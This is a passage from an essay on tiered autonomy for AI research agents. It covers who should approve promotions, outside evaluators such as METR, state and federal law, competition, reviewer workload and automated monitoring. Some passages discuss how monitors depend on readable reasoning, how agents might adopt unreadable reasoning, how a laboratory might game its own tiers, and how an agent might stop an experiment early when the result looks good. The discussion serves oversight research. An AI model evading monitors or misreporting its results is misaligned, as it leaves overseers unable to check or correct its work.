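The laboratory could have the agent assess each new model and keep its assessment sealed until people have finished theirs. Agreement over six models would show that the agent reasons much as the people do, including where they are wrong. Disagreement could be more useful, for instance if the agent identified a dependence between two experiments and people then confirmed it. Even a few such successes would make the agent a valuable critic, which is a much smaller role than writing the assessment people rely on.

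Tier 5 also bars an agent from assessing a model it helped train. A copy of that agent shouldn't do the assessment either, because the two share blind spots.

### Who should decide

The research team knows an agent best. It may know, for example, that the agent tends to stop an experiment as soon as the result looks good. But the team also gains most from promoting the agent, because it gets more work done while reading less of the agent's work. The team should supply the evidence, and it could probably also make the decision for tiers 1 and 2, where a mistake mostly wastes computing time.

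For the higher tiers, somebody else should decide. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how this might work in an imagined US government project to build AI that matches humans at every cognitive task. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve the training of new models, any expansion of a system's permissions, and "red lines" on how much authority AI systems could have over research.

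Hastings-Woodhouse would have a separate team estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, with no say in what to do about it, an idea she takes from a 1983 National Research Council report on hazardous chemicals. People who decide whether to go ahead have to weigh the benefits, which can distort their view of the risk. The report did not recommend entirely separate staff for the two jobs, because they might stop talking to each other. She prefers separation anyway, with frequent meetings between the teams. This seems right for promotions too, though the meetings matter a good deal, since a safety team that rarely talks to the researchers could easily miss what they know about an agent's usual behavior.

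On the illustrative ladder, a separate safety team could decide on promotion to tiers 3 and 4, and promotion to tier 5 could also require the agreement of outsiders. Demotion should be easier. The research team, the safety team or the outsiders should each be able to move the agent down if they see a serious problem, while the others investigate.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders gain little from promoting an AI researcher to a higher tier, but they have mostly had to rely on what laboratories choose to publish. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

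The passage comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September 2026 essay in which Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

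Anthropic began bringing in independent evaluators in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work, that SecureBio and Accenture were also acting as evaluators, and that the company was in early talks with others. It says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

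CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR can also explain publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

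Anthropic has in effect published tiers for its evaluators before publishing any for its agents. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of the three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish freely. Those at the lowest, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Less is publicly known about OpenAI's progress, although METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in its monitoring earlier in the year. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls both companies' commitments excellent but thinks they have not fully held up in practice. He approves of the laboratories letting evaluators in, but says that protecting their intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying. Decisions about tiers would depend heavily on logs of what an agent did, but probably little on details of model architecture.

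Six people also can't check very much. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and he wants their number to grow with the models' capabilities.

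He is probably right about the volume, but outsiders don't have to read everything to be useful in promotions. They could choose which errors to plant in agents' work, keep them secret from the laboratory, and publish how many the laboratory's reviewers found. Six people could manage that, and it would be harder for the laboratory to game than a test it had written itself. The outsiders would still have only influence, because they could publish a concern but couldn't stop a promotion.

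### What the law could add

State laws could give outsiders a firmer role. According to The Decoder, Anthropic supported transparency bills including SB 315 in Illinois, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought such laws were enough.

An audit law like the one in Illinois, or a registry of auditors like California's, can't establish tiers of autonomy. An auditor needs a standard to check a company against. If a laboratory hasn't written down what its agents must show before they get more autonomy, even an excellent auditor can't tell whether the laboratory granted it too early. A registry can help people identify qualified auditors, but it doesn't set how much evidence those auditors should demand.

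Companies can also write a weaker document for the auditors. Zvi complains that Anthropic submitted a separate compliance framework under California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy "for real". A law that covered tiers would have to apply to the rules a laboratory actually uses when giving its agents access.

Amodei's proposals for federal law go further. In June he called for qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, one of which is automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as America's aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. This would give outsiders a veto over a model, but setting an agent's tier would need a narrower power, such as letting a model run experiments but not direct another model's training.

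Some critics think this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts doubt Amodei's November proposals would stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Others object to the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. This objection supports splitting the power to promote an agent between several bodies, but it is a weaker argument against letting each of them demote one.

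### Competition

A laboratory that follows strict tiers while its rivals don't may lose its lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google has meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Meeting the bar for tier 4 could take 6,000 working days, if two people each spend a day checking each of 3,000 outputs. Fifty reviewers would need about five and a half months, which is longer than most laboratories' lead. A large company can hire more reviewers, but a small one may not be able to afford even fifty. This fits another of Le Pogam's complaints, that when only rich laboratories can afford to follow a rule, it lets them shut everyone else out.

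Amodei hopes competition can also spread safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A published ladder could spread this way, but so could a weak copy. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company like xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. A laboratory could game a ladder too, by adopting all five tiers and setting easy tests for each.

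In a July 2026 letter, some laboratory staff asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Peter Wildeford told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option to slow down later, rather than a pause. A shared standard for the top tiers would be a modest use of such tools, and each laboratory would lose less by waiting because its rivals would have to wait too.

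### How much people would have to read

The other pressure on a ladder comes from the sheer amount of work that agents produce. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates it for 10,000 agents that each write about 1,000 tokens a second:

10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10¹² tokens a day

He compares this with 1,000 reviewers who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together they can read about 600 million words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day. If a token is about a word, the agents write 10,000 times as much as the reviewers can read. For the reviewers to keep up, a summary would have to fit 33 books of 300 pages onto a single page.

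Lermen expects the gap to grow to about a million to one by 2030, because the world's AI computing power has been doubling every seven months and more computing power could run more agents. The estimate leaves out more efficient AI software, which would widen the gap further.

The speed of 1,000 tokens a second is probably too high, since it comes from a test of one 400-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's chips. Agents also wait for experiments to finish, although Lermen expects other agents to use the computing power in the meantime. Even if the agents were ten times slower, they would still write 1,000 times as much as the people could read.

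The comparison is more misleading about what people need to read, because reviewers don't read every thought a human scientist had. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents finishes one project a week, and a person can check its code and report in a day. With a five-day working week, the laboratory needs 2,000 reviewers, which is twice Lermen's 1,000 but far fewer than 10,000 times as many. The main difficulty is that a day may not be enough to find the worst problems, some of which may appear only in the logs nobody reads.

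Reviewers also get worse at checking with practice. Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation in which people check less carefully after the first few results turn out well. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. Planted errors would help a laboratory notice the decline, so the illustrative ladder demotes agents from tier 3 when reviewers start to miss more of them. This applies even to an agent that has done nothing wrong, because the tier depends on people being able to check its work.

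Automated monitors can do much of the reading, and many work by following a model's written reasoning. Lermen warns that researchers are already developing methods for models to reason without readable text. An agent might adopt one of these methods for its successor to improve efficiency, without intending to hide anything. A laboratory should therefore require a person's approval on tiers 3 and 4 for any change that makes agents harder to monitor.

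*Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents widen the gap by producing more work, and because people who no longer do the research lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents also keep extensive logs, a laboratory can monitor them continuously in a way human staff would never accept, and automation could free researchers to do more checking.

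Two of its proposed metrics would be particularly useful for a ladder. One is a list of the actions agents may take at each level of human approval, which is close to a first draft of the tiers. The other is the share of agents' outputs with defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed them. If 1 percent of closely reviewed outputs are defective, compared with 6 percent of lightly reviewed ones, the laboratory knows roughly what it would give up by moving from full review to sampling. It would have to assign outputs to each kind of review at random, because people spend more time on work that looks suspicious.

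A laboratory can also limit how much there is to review. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that making research 30 times faster could require at least 30 times as many hours of oversight, and recommends a hard limit on the speedup. On tier 3, fifty reviewers who check each output in pairs can handle about 25 outputs a day. Once the agents produce more than that, the laboratory should stop adding agents, even if more have qualified for the tier. Otherwise some outputs will not get the review that tier 3 requires, and all the agents will in effect be on tier 4 without the laboratory having decided to move them there.

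### What slow promotion costs

Holding agents back can also make AI less safe. Lermen argues that laboratories will automate capability research first, because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster but hard even to define honesty or a willingness to accept correction. Alignment researchers also have to answer conceptual questions that capability researchers can mostly ignore, such as what a model should do when two people it serves give it conflicting instructions.

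A ladder for alignment agents alone would therefore slow alignment research, which is already behind, while the models it has to deal with get stronger. Lermen combines growth in computing power and software efficiency and finds that effective computing power doubles about every 3.7 months. If that trend continues, effective computing power triples while an alignment agent waits six months for a promotion.

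People can't read everything the agents produce, so they need automated monitors they can trust. Lermen points out that building a trustworthy monitor is itself a goal of alignment research. A laboratory that keeps its best agents out of this research may therefore have to wait longer for the tools it needs to move them safely to higher tiers.

A rough calculation shows when the wait is worth it. Suppose alignment research goes 1.2 times as fast as it would without agents when they are on tier 2, and 1.8 times as fast when they are on tier 4. Delaying the promotion by six months then costs 3.6 months' worth of safety research. If the agents have a flaw that nobody has noticed, promoting them early sets the research back by 12 months, because other work comes to rely on their results. Promoting them at once is better on average if

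(1 − chance of a flaw) × 3.6 > chance of a flaw × 12

which holds as long as the chance of a flaw is below about 23 percent. A laboratory that insisted on near certainty before every promotion would often make safety worse.

The same reasoning barely supports early promotion to tier 5. If releasing a dangerous model were as bad as losing 100 years of research, the acceptable chance of a flaw would fall to about 0.3 percent, and nobody could show from a handful of assessments that the chance was that low.

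For the middle tiers, a laboratory can reduce the harm from waiting without requiring less evidence. It can review its alignment agents' work first, so that they collect their evidence sooner. It can also apply the same tiers and the same limits on unreviewed work to its capability agents, so that both kinds of research wait for human reviewers to catch up.
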